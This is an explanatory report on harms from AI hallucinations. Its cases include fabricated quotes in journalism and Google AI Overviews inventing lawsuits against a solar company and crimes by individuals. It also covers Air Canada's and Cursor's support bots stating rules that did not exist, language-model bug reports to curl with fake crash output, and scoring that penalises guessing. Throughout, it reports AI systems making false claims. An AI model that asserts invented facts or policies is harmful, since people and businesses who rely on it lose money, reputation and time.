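TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site took the article down two days after publication and replaced it with an editor's note. In the note, Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". A review of recent work had found no other cases. The site's written AI policy already required clear labels on AI-generated material, but a reporter who believes he is copying a real person's words won't know to label them. Ars Technica later dismissed Edwards.

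The retraction was quick and open, and the note said plainly that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. It was posted at the original article's address, so anyone following an old link would find it. Someone who had already read the article that Friday would have learned of the retraction only by returning to the page or seeing coverage elsewhere.

Some sites do not correct such errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The site has no connection with the newspaper USA Today. One of the invented experts, Javier Morales, appeared in an article about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan, a subject that has little to do with digital rights. Techdirt republished the EFF's account in June 2026.

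The EFF tried to reach the site through its listed contacts and got no answer. The site then published another article on 9 June, this time quoting an invented executive director of the organisation. The EFF could not establish how the quotations came about, and acknowledged that the site might be making them up without AI. A language model is still the most likely explanation. A model writing a news article tends to add an expert because news articles usually have one, and the EFF is a plausible employer for a technology expert.

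The Sun-Times and Ars Technica had subscribers and reputations to protect, so they published corrections within days of being exposed. A site that publishes cheap articles under a name close to a famous newspaper's loses little when exposed, which may explain why it did not reply. The EFF could only warn the public, and it acknowledged that this leaves the checking to readers.

### Do corrections reach the people who saw the error?

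Nobody has published a count of how many people saw any of these errors and later saw the correction. The political scientists Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact checks of false articles almost never reached the people who had read them. People wrote those articles, but there is no obvious reason why corrections of an invented book list or quotation would reach readers more often.

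Full Fact's second round of questions shows that a fact check can change what a chatbot tells the next person who asks. But chatbots do not normally send a correction to people who asked earlier, and the old answer remains in screenshots and in posts that quote it.

Links let readers discover errors for themselves, but most readers may not click them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. The figure is self-reported, so the real one could be lower.

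Publishers can also lose trust over errors they did not make. In a BBC survey published alongside the broadcasters' study, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

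## False statements about people and companies

When Apple's software put a false alert under the BBC's name, the BBC could tell its large audience that it hadn't written it. A small company has no such audience, and may not learn that a chatbot has made up a claim about it until customers start to leave. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, sued Google over such a claim in March 2025. It says several customers believed the claim and took their business elsewhere.

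### A lawsuit that never happened

On 2 September 2024, Wolf River's staff found that an AI Overview, one of Google's AI-written search summaries, described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, including high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. The court file, Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), reproduces several versions of the answer. They dated the supposed lawsuit to 2022 or March 2024, depending on the wording of the search. One version implied that Wolf River had been party to settlements that returned over $300,000 to consumers.

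The attorney general had sued other solar firms in both of those years, and the model apparently attributed those lawsuits to the company named in the search. The first answer cited four sources. Two of them, the attorney general's announcement and a local radio station's report, concerned the 2022 lawsuit and did not mention Wolf River. The others were a newspaper article about hidden solar fees and a customer's review of the company. The link to the attorney general's website gave readers good reason to trust the summary, and they would have had to open the page to find that it did not mention Wolf River.

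The claim soon spread beyond the summary. Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Google says such suggestions reflect real searches, so worried customers may have helped spread the claim by looking it up. On 27 February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that the company was "also being sued by the MN attorney general". A screenshot from 5 March shows that comment among Google's ordinary search results, where anyone who scrolled down to check the summary could take it as confirmation. Wolf River blames the AI Overview for the comment, which is likely but unproven.

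Some versions also advised readers to contact the attorney general if they felt misled. Wolf River says several customers filed complaints and that Google had directed them to, which Google denies. If Wolf River is right, a false report of legal trouble prompted the kind of complaints that can start an investigation.

### The lost contracts

The complaint describes four losses in the nine days before Wolf River sued.

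| Date in 2025 | What Wolf River lost | Reason the customer gave |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A $39,680 contract | Lawsuits that appeared when the customer "Googled" the company |
| 4 March | A $26,400 proposal | Online research showing a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| 5 March | A $150,000 contract | Google's statements, even after the chief executive said they were false |
| 11 March | Solar and lighting projects worth $174,044 | "Several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office |

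These add up to about $390,000, far less than Wolf River claims. In a letter served with the complaint, it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

The four cases are good evidence that the company lost some business because of the statement, especially the case of the customer who named Google and would not be reassured. They are weak evidence for the larger sums, because none dates from 2024 and the figures are prices. A court would normally subtract the cost of the panels and labour that Wolf River no longer had to supply. A solar company can also lose sales because of interest rates, changes in subsidies or ordinary bad reviews. But many customers who read the false answer would have gone elsewhere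 without giving a reason, so the real loss is probably higher than $390,000.

### Google's defence and the state of the case

In its three-page formal answer of April 2025, Google mostly lists defences without arguing them. It invokes the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Google also blames Wolf River's own "actions or inactions" and failure to limit the damage.

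Section 230 fits ordinary search results much better than this summary. If a newspaper had falsely reported the lawsuit and Google had linked to it, the newspaper would have provided the information. But according to the complaint, no source contained the claim, so Google's own model must have supplied it. The defence about limiting the damage may be stronger, because six months passed between the discovery of the false claim and the filing of the complaint, which does not describe any request to Google to correct the answer during that time.

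Google has said publicly that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it "acted quickly to fix it". PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that on 11 November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the false claim about a lawsuit. Some searches from May 2025 in the court file are less persuasive because they combined the company's name with "mn attorney general solar", a hint that the November search did not contain.

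No court has decided whether Google is liable. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed the deadline. Google had 30 days to act once it could tell that more than $75,000 was at stake, and the letter claiming $24.7 million had arrived with the lawsuit in March. Missing the deadline may matter, because large companies generally prefer federal judges, who are more likely to dismiss a case early. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

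### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

OpenAI won the best-known earlier case largely because the only person who read the false statement did not believe it. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. The lawsuit did not involve Walters.

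Riehl was unusually well placed to recognize that the accusation was false. He sat on the foundation's board, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and he knew that this version of ChatGPT had no information as recent as the lawsuit. He knew it was false within 90 minutes, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He never published the accusation. Walters sued anyway, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

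In an American defamation case, the plaintiff generally has to prove that a statement was false and harmful to their reputation, that a reasonable reader could take it as fact, and that the defendant communicated it to a third person, which lawyers call publication. The plaintiff must also show fault. For a private person or company, this usually means negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Finally, the plaintiff must prove damage, except for some serious accusations where the law presumes it.

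| Element | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Wolf River v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | One answer to one journalist | Answers to anyone who ran certain searches |
| Reasonable belief | The reader soon knew the claim was false | Customers allegedly believed it and left |
| Fault | The judge found neither negligence nor actual malice | Undecided; negligence is probably enough |
| Damage | The judge found none that Walters could recover | About $390,000 itemised, far more claimed |

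Wolf River's case is clearly stronger on belief and damage, and Eugene Volokh, the law professor behind The Volokh Conspiracy, calls it "considerably stronger" than earlier ones for similar reasons. But belief alone won't settle the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the test under Georgia law is whether a statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts". If Minnesota's court applies a similar test, Wolf River will have to show that its customers were reasonable to trust a summary at the top of a Google search.

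The ruling on fault in *Walters* may help Google more than the rest of the decision, because it did not depend on what Riehl knew. Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, stresses that the company "leads the industry" in reducing hallucinations and warns users about them. That shows OpenAI was more careful than its competitors, but the whole industry could still be releasing products too early. Wolf River's best answer is probably what happened after it complained, because Google has known about this falsehood since March 2025 at the latest, whatever care it took beforehand.

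### Errors that return after a warning

A court in Munich ruled against Google in a similar dispute in 2026. Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" after the names of the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. People who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that answered "Yes" and described the company as "known for dubious business practices". According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the model had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, but that a search on 10 February 2026 returned much the same answer.

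Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this argument, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. They called the overview "a self-contained statement" and found that it contained no warning that it might be unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google announced in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). The publishers had an easier task than Wolf River, because a German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding that the company was careless or that anyone lost money.

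Two American lawsuits against Google have also survived attempts to end them. The first was brought by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He had already sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he was at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser. In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million over answers that allegedly portrayed him as a child rapist and a convicted abuser. In July 2026 Google failed to stop the suit, according to Claims Journal (2026).

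Starbuck will probably have to prove actual malice, which is difficult when no person wrote the statement. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a "sensational" theory for proving it, based on output from Google's chatbot that allegedly revealed the company's motives. Such output would be very weak evidence, since a model that invents a crime can just as easily invent its developer's motives.

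James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, has a more promising approach, because repeated warnings to a company's employees could show that the company knew about the errors. He alleges that he told Google its AI Overviews were wrong about him, and that they kept making false claims until at least late September 2026. One stated that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", although his complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. A judge in Illinois let part of his suit proceed in September, and he filed an amended version on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

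Keene's prison work inspired the television series *Black Bird*, in which he befriends a suspected serial killer to get a confession. The model may well have attributed the suspected killer's prison sentence to Keene. *Libel by Chatbot* (Browning, 2026) covers two earlier disputes of this type. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal, as one of the culprits. Microsoft's search engine confused Jeffery Battle, an American businessman, with a convicted terrorist who had almost the same name. Errors like these are especially convincing because anyone who looks up the crime will find that it happened.

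False statements are also hard to remove, because a model writes a new answer for every search and its developer has to block every way of phrasing the same falsehood. OpenAI at one point stopped ChatGPT from writing Brian Hood's name at all, which works but also stops the chatbot from discussing anyone else with that name.

### Holmen and the European accuracy principle

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The false story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

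Holmen would have had difficulty suing for defamation. He had asked the question himself, and nobody else is known to have received the same answer, so there was no clear publication. European data protection law does not require publication. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what they use it for. The person does not have to show that anyone believed the data or that it caused a loss.

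In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warning ChatGPT users that answers may be wrong is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is meant to generate likely text, not to keep a register of facts about people. The task force accepted that training was not necessarily meant to produce accurate information, but pointed out that users were likely to take the answers as fact. Its reading is right, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty to be accurate by adding a disclaimer.

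Finding a remedy is harder. ChatGPT had gained web search by the time noyb complained, and no longer called Holmen a murderer. The group nevertheless wanted OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, arguing that the model might still contain the falsehood. But the model probably never held a record of Holmen's supposed crime. It more likely made up a typical crime story about an unfamiliar Norwegian name, much as it makes up a birthday for an unfamiliar person. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, and that people's rights apply to the models' inputs and outputs. If so, a regulator can require OpenAI to stop the false answer, but the model may contain nothing to erase.

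noyb had already met this problem with an actual birthday. In an earlier complaint, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could only block it, along with other information about the same person.

### The senator and Gemma

In late October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation involving a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign. She did not run for the state senate until 1998. The links in the answer led to error pages or unrelated articles. Blackburn rejected the word "hallucination" and called the answer defamation.

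Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. The company said Gemma was meant for developers and was never intended to answer factual questions from the public. Developers kept their access, and Google could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. The removal made casual users less likely to see such an answer but did not correct the model.

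Google responded much faster to Blackburn than to Wolf River. The invented lawsuit against Wolf River was still appearing 14 months after the company's staff had found it. Blackburn's position as a senator no doubt helped, but withdrawing Gemma from one website also had very little effect on Google's business, whereas AI Overviews are part of its main product.

### Invented company rules

A company can also suffer from false statements by its own chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow such claims after travel and refused to refund the difference.

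The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed in February 2024, saying there was no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada also argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information that a customer reasonably relied on. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

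*Moffatt v. Air Canada* may not involve hallucination, although people often cite it as a case about it. The chatbot conversation took place in the month ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may have been an older program repeating a badly written script. The ruling did not depend on the technology, so it is more useful as a guide to newer chatbots, but this small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

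In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, a bot named "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature, though no such rule existed. The invented rule hurt customers because programmers often work on several machines. As the reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, people said they were cancelling or threatened to.

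Cursor's staff explained on Reddit that the bot's answer was wrong and that users could work on as many machines as they liked. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, refunded the user who had written in and promised to label the bot's emails as AI-generated. Users really had been logged out without explanation, which made the false answer easy to believe.

Anysphere corrected the error by Cursor's bot much faster than Air Canada corrected its chatbot's, but it also had a financial reason to do so. Its bot had invented a restriction that was driving customers away, whereas Air Canada's had promised a customer a benefit that the airline saved money by denying. Moffatt was out of pocket for more than a year and had to bring a case to recover a few hundred dollars. He also needed proof, which he had only because he had kept a screenshot. Most customers would probably have given up. Anysphere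 lost some subscribers and goodwill, and its users mostly lost time.

Neither company could easily have avoided the cost, because each dealt directly with the people its chatbot had misled. Wolf River does not have a customer's leverage over Google, because it was not using the product when the error appeared and had no subscription to cancel. Yet it was Wolf River that lost the contracts.

### What a warning can do

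AI companies usually respond to demands for liability by saying that they tell users to check. *Walters* gives this argument some legal support. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, called the likely result of the case "sound public policy" because it encourages developers to warn users repeatedly and to invest in reducing errors. It also thinks a newspaper that prints a chatbot's false claim should be easier to sue than the chatbot's maker. That seems fair when the newspaper could have checked the claim. An Indian outlet used a chatbot to write an article falsely claiming that the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning was on trial for sexual misconduct, and Microsoft's MSN portal carried it with his photograph. Fanning has sued both the outlet and Microsoft.

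Ryan and colleagues point out, however, that *Walters* is a narrow precedent because the reader knew the truth and did not pass the claim on. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also stresses that the case left open questions about reasonable reliance and disclaimers. A warning on a chatbot that a journalist has used many times differs from one that a homeowner has to click to see. Wolf River says Google's notice appeared only after a click on "Show more". It read "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." A customer choosing solar panels was not looking for legal advice, and the notice would not have told them that the lawsuit might not exist. By May 2025 Google had changed the notice to "AI responses may include mistakes", which is clearer.

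Even a prominent warning protects only the person who reads it. Wolf River cannot stop a customer from ignoring the warning, and even a cautious customer might avoid the company without checking the claim, because a lawsuit sounds serious and other installers are available. The developer is the only party that can change the system, and it earns money from the answers. Both facts are strong reasons to make it pay when a false statement harms someone who never used the product.

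The best objection to liability is that it could make chatbots less useful on questions that matter. Minnesota's attorney general really had accused several solar firms of cheating homeowners, and a customer about to spend $40,000 has good reason to ask whether an installer is one of them. If every error could lead to a lawsuit, Google might decline to answer any question about legal trouble, which would protect dishonest companies as well as Wolf River. Holding developers liable mainly for falsehoods that continue after a clear complaint would reduce that risk, because they would not have to guarantee every answer. This rule would not have prevented the contract losses Wolf River suffered before it complained, but it would give Google a strong reason to keep the claim from reappearing.

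## Invented security flaws reported to software projects

Since late 2023, strangers have been sending the maintainers of free software reports of security flaws that a language model made up. Wolf River Electric lost contracts because customers believed a false claim, but maintainers seldom believe these reports for long. They still have to investigate each one before they can reject it.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates it has about thirty billion installations. He regularly publishes figures on the security reports the project receives.

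### Why every report needs a human reader

A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a security flaw to the developers. curl started one in 2019 through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports and keeps them private while developers fix the flaw. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws by July 2025. That is about $1,100 per flaw, which he considered far cheaper than hiring professionals.

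The offer also attracts people who hope to get lucky. In January 2024, Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the team had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 described real security flaws and 77 were useful in other ways, mostly by pointing to ordinary bugs. The other 66% were worthless, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly because they looked careless.

Language models made worthless reports look careful. On 28 December 2023 a user reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error. He then questioned the user until the afternoon, when he concluded that the error did not exist. He could not reject the report just because it read like a chatbot's work, since people who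 find real flaws also use chatbots to improve their English.

These reports come from strangers, like the false murder tip sent to the Philadelphia police, and ignoring a true report could do far more harm than investigating a false one. A serious flaw in curl could expose billions of devices, so the curl team puts security reports ahead of almost all its other work.

### A crash that never happened

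On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user called evilginx sent curl a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to load web pages, and it carries several transfers, called streams, over one connection. According to the report, a malicious server could tell curl that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other, and this loop would corrupt curl's memory, crash it, and might let an attacker run code on the victim's computer.

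The report seemed to contain everything needed to confirm the flaw. It had a patch (a set of code changes) to turn aioquic, a Python tool, into a malicious server, and a script to launch the attack. It also had output from a debugger, a program that shows what another program was doing when it failed. The crash supposedly occurred in a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. Part of the processor's memory had filled with the code for the letter A, which matched the long strings of As that the attack script sent.

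The patch did not work with current versions of the Python tool. *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting "AI slop" vulnerabilities* (Purdy, 2025) reports that when the curl team asked about this, the user explained, unasked, what a cyclic dependency is and gave basic instructions for applying a patch. The user never supplied a working one. Stenberg's reply about the function was "There is no function named like this", according to The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025). ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so the function's name was plausible in the same way as an invented article in a real journal.

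The team closed the report and made it public as an example. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg analyzes what appears to be the same report. The crash it describes does not happen, and the debugger session and memory contents are made up.

Some clues were visible from the start. The patch identified two versions of a file as "1a2b3c4" and "d4e5f6a", although real identifiers of this kind look random. The crash appeared under the heading "Expected Output", and the space after "Prepared by" was blank. But a clumsy report can still describe a real flaw, so these clues did not prove the report false. Even a missing function is not always proof. Harry Sintonen, who analysed the report, noted that when challenged, such reporters refer to some older or newer version of the software. He concluded that finding the discrepancies takes up the time of experts,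 who are scarce.

Sintonen believes the user was deliberately exploiting organisations that would rather pay a bounty than hire someone to check their reports. The New Stack reports that the same account had apparently earned over $1,900 from other organisations, including Adobe and Starbucks. That does not prove fraud, because those earlier reports may have been genuine. Stenberg thinks many people who send such reports believe they are helping. If so, they believe the model's false claims themselves, but maintainers have to do the same checking whether or not the reporter is sincere.

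### Hours per genuine flaw

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that curl received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025, and that about one in 20 was genuine. Three or four people checked each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it.

| Estimate | People per report | Hours each | Hours per report | Hours per genuine flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
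| Low | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Middle | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 70 |
| High | 4 | 3 | 12 | 240 |

This calculation assumes that true and false reports take equally long to assess, and that Stenberg's figures, which he based on experience rather than time sheets, are typical of the whole period. It leaves out the time spent repairing and announcing a flaw. The middle row also relies on a guess that one hour each was normal. With the same hours per report and the 15% success rate of the bounty's first years, the range would have been about 10 to 80 hours, so the time needed to find a genuine flaw had roughly tripled.

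AI may not have caused all of that increase. Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model. Those reports took up 6 to 48 of the hours. Without them, the share of genuine reports would still have been only about 6%. He also complained of more "human slop" and suspected that AI had written some of it, so the true share of AI slop was probably higher than 20%.

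Most of the seven people on curl's security team did not work on the project full time. Stenberg wrote that some might have only three hours a week for it, and one false report could use up all of them. The maintainers' checks kept nearly all the invented flaws from going any further, whereas West Midlands Police failed to make such checks before reporting a fictitious football match. The burden on curl was the checking itself, because someone with a chatbot can produce a report in minutes, while several experts may need hours to disprove it. Stenberg compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with requests until it cannot serve anyone else.

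### From warnings to the end of the bounty

In May 2025 Stenberg added a question to the reporting form: "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" Reporters who answered yes could expect further questions, and the project would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. He said curl had "still not seen a single valid security report done with AI help". Under new guidelines, reporters were to verify whatever an AI tool found and describe the problem in their own words.

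The question could reveal where a claim came from only if the reporter answered honestly. Bans did little because a banned user could open another account the next week. Stenberg's public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, grew from 21 entries in July to 36 by late November.

Some people suggested charging reporters a deposit, refunded if their report was sound. Stenberg thought this would be hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Others suggested having a chatbot screen the reports, and one commentator found that ChatGPT o3 correctly identified the HTTP/3 report as technically unsound. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, had already argued against using AI to filter AI because it would only increase the use of generative AI. A more practical objection is that a filter would sometimes reject a report of a real flaw without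 anyone noticing.

In January 2026 Stenberg announced *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), effective on the last day of the month. "We have to try to brake the flood in order not to drown", he told the Swedish electronics site behind *cURL removes bug bounties*. The share of reports that described real flaws had fallen below 5%, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*

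It is hard to say how much ending the payments helped. Reports dropped sharply in February, but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg acknowledged in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move might have been part of the reason. The project went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty, and reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Money had therefore not been the main reason people sent reports. It may have been why they sent so many bad ones, because the slop did not return when the number of reports rose, but AI tools were also improving quickly, which may explain some of the change in quality.

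### AI tools that found real flaws

AI had been useful to curl by the time the bounty ended. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the Swedish site as reporting that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In May 2026 blog posts, he credited three AI-powered tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were security flaws. One of the tools came from Aisle, whose engineers checked its findings. Aisle eventually found 35 published flaws in curl, more than any other group or person.

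Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of genuine reports was back to 15–16%. By November the project had confirmed 81 flaws that year, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years. Invented flaws have not disappeared, however. In August the project banned a researcher who, Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of the 14th, seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI".

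One genuine report resembled the false one of May 2025. On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new OSS Scanner, reported that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory during an upload and possibly run code on the user's computer. Unlike the false report, this one included a complete test environment for reproducing the problem, and curl's maintainers confirmed it within hours. Stenberg called the flaw one of curl's worst in a long time, though he thought a successful attack was unlikely.

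Reports to other projects have also improved. Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Among reports that showed signs of AI use and that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about five percentage points per quarter. This makes it less likely that curl's reports improved mainly because it ended its bounty. The study used language models to classify the reports, with people settling disagreements, and it could detect only AI use that left some trace. It also covers public bug reports of all kinds, so its rates may not apply to private security reports.

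In the same study, reports whose authors used AI to reproduce a bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, while using AI to write the report made no measurable difference. This is only a correlation, and people who bother to reproduce a bug may be more careful anyway. AI-written reproductions also need checking, because maintainers rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of others.

### A flood of accurate reports

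As reports improved, curl spent fewer hours per genuine flaw, but its total workload grew. If 15% of reports were genuine and each took as long to assess as in 2025, the project would again need 10 to 80 hours to find each flaw. But by May 2026 it was receiving more than one report a day instead of two a week, which raises the weekly total from 3–24 hours to at least 10–84. The real figure is probably higher, because good reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg. His wife had begun to worry about his working hours, and he was concerned for his teammates.

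The project therefore changed its rules again. It refused all security reports in July 2026, a break that Stenberg called possibly its best decision in a long while in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). In October, after about ten reports a day arrived for several days, the team began requiring people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. The rule took effect on 26 October, and serious flaws stay private. Stenberg admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before users receive the fix.

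Many opponents of AI tell him to ignore these reports. He replies in *ignore the slop* that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, so a ban on AI-assisted reports would now also exclude the true ones.

The remaining errors are mostly exaggerations. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed security flaws, and the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs mislabeled as security flaws, and three were not bugs at all. The last report had the facts backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg notes that the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the number confirmed. The project had asked for the scan, but he wrote that it might reconsider taking part if the findings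 remained so trivial.

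## Changes to models and products meant to limit the spread

curl's maintainers had to disprove invented flaws one at a time, after a model had written them and a stranger had sent them in. The companies that build models and chatbots can act earlier. They can train a model to decline when it is unsure, check its answers before anyone reads them, or stop an agent from submitting something false.

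### Scoring that rewards abstention

Since most tests give no credit for "I don't know", a guess can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. Call this threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

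*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points. That is exactly zero when *p* equals *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, apparently by mistake.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. With no penalty for errors, it could expect +0.6 points from the same guess. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90% gives 9.

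Some exams for people already deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the penalty. Otherwise, a model that guesses readily ranks higher under a small penalty and a cautious one ranks higher under a large penalty, so the ranking depends on an undisclosed penalty. They want the rule in mainstream tests too, such as SWE-bench, which measures software repair. A good result on a separate hallucination test matters little if models lose points for abstaining on all the others.

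In OpenAI's figures for one test, a GPT-5 model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong, according to Particle News' *OpenAI says incentives drive AI hallucinations, calls for scoreboard overhaul*. The GPT-5 model got 22% right and o4-mini got 24%, so scoring that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher despite its many more errors.

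| Marking, per 100 questions | GPT-5 model | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Errors cost 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Errors cost 3 points | −56 | −201 |

Under ordinary marking, o4-mini scored higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With either penalty, a model that declined every question would have outscored both models.

### Have developers adopted it?

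Developers and testers have adopted the idea in part. Two months after Kalai and colleagues' paper, Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test of factual knowledge that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), draws on their argument against rewarding guesses. The company also included the test in its general index of model quality, so a model that guesses too much can fall in the overall ranking (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*). Artificial Analysis found that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but ranked third on the net score because it got about 37% of the questions wrong. The best net score rose from 33 that month to 67 in December, even though the company had since removed questions that had become too easy.

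Anthropic uses the same net score in its own evaluations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score. OpenAI instead reports GPT-6 Astra's error rates on flagged conversations, including how often the model repeats the mistake a user flagged. These figures are useful, but error rates have the opposite flaw to accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero.

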